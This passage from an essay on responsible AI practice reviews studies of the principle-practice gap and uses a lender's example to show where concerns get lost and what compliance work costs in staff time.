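Researchers commonly describe these problems as a gap between principles and practice. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) gives five explanations for the gap, including a divide between disciplines and an excess of tools. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) concludes that guidelines still fail to affect practice, partly because they are abstract and success is hard to measure. Cools (2025) interviewed 22 experts for *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* and found a discernible gap at the BBC.

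In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) object to the metaphor of a gap between principles and practices because it suggests that the two are separate and fixed, and that work runs only from principles to practices. In three start-ups, they found people revising both together as their values and circumstances changed.

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who build or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. People who shared the same aim made opposite choices about personal data, and lack of commitment is an unlikely explanation in this field. An investigator wanted to combine as much personal data as possible to find victims, while a chatbot developer kept no user accounts because an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder.

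They identify four points at which a concern can get lost, and the lender could lose the problem with fortnightly pay at any of them:

| Where the concern gets lost | Example at the lender | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | The team assumes that everyone gets paid monthly | Ask applicants before designing the form |
| Something else outweighs it | The launch date wins, and nobody records why | Record the decision and who bears the cost |
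| The person who sees it cannot act | The data scientist has no say over the form | Give someone the authority and time to change it |
| The product does not keep the solution | A redesign removes the question about pay periods | Link the question to its requirement and test it in every release |

A company that treats all four as a training problem will solve only the first, if that.

The critics are right that people often work out what a principle means while building the product. The lender had no definition of "appropriate" accuracy until it examined its own loans. But the three start-ups were actively rewriting their principles, which makes them a favourable sample, and the 14 interviews record people's own accounts of their work. The word "gap" is also still accurate once a requirement has a number. If the limit is two wrong dates a month and customers receive five, practice has fallen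 short of the requirement, even if the team has learned from the work.

Some narrowing is inevitable when a principle is turned into a number. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* suggests asking how reversible that narrowing is and how responsive it is to outsiders' complaints. The lender therefore reviews its measures every year, together with the complaints that no measure covered. It changes limits only for future releases, so that nobody can get a failed product approved by changing the limit it missed.

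### What the work costs

There is little published evidence on cost. Deng and colleagues report shortages of time, staff and money but do not estimate what the work costs. Rao and colleagues list financial costs, computing and hiring qualified experts among the barriers to monitoring.

A team can estimate how much staff time its requirements take. When the vendor replaces the language model, the lender's staff read about 1,650 graded answers at two minutes each, which takes 55 hours, so four replacements a year would take 220 hours. The exception for group B takes far more time. Two officers each spend six minutes on every refusal, and with about 2,700 refusals a month, that adds up to 540 hours a month, or 1,620 hours before the exception expires. If the engineers could repair the payslip reader and repeat the tests in 300 hours, postponing the release would take less than a fifth of the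 staff time that the exception requires. The managing director should see both figures before signing the exception.
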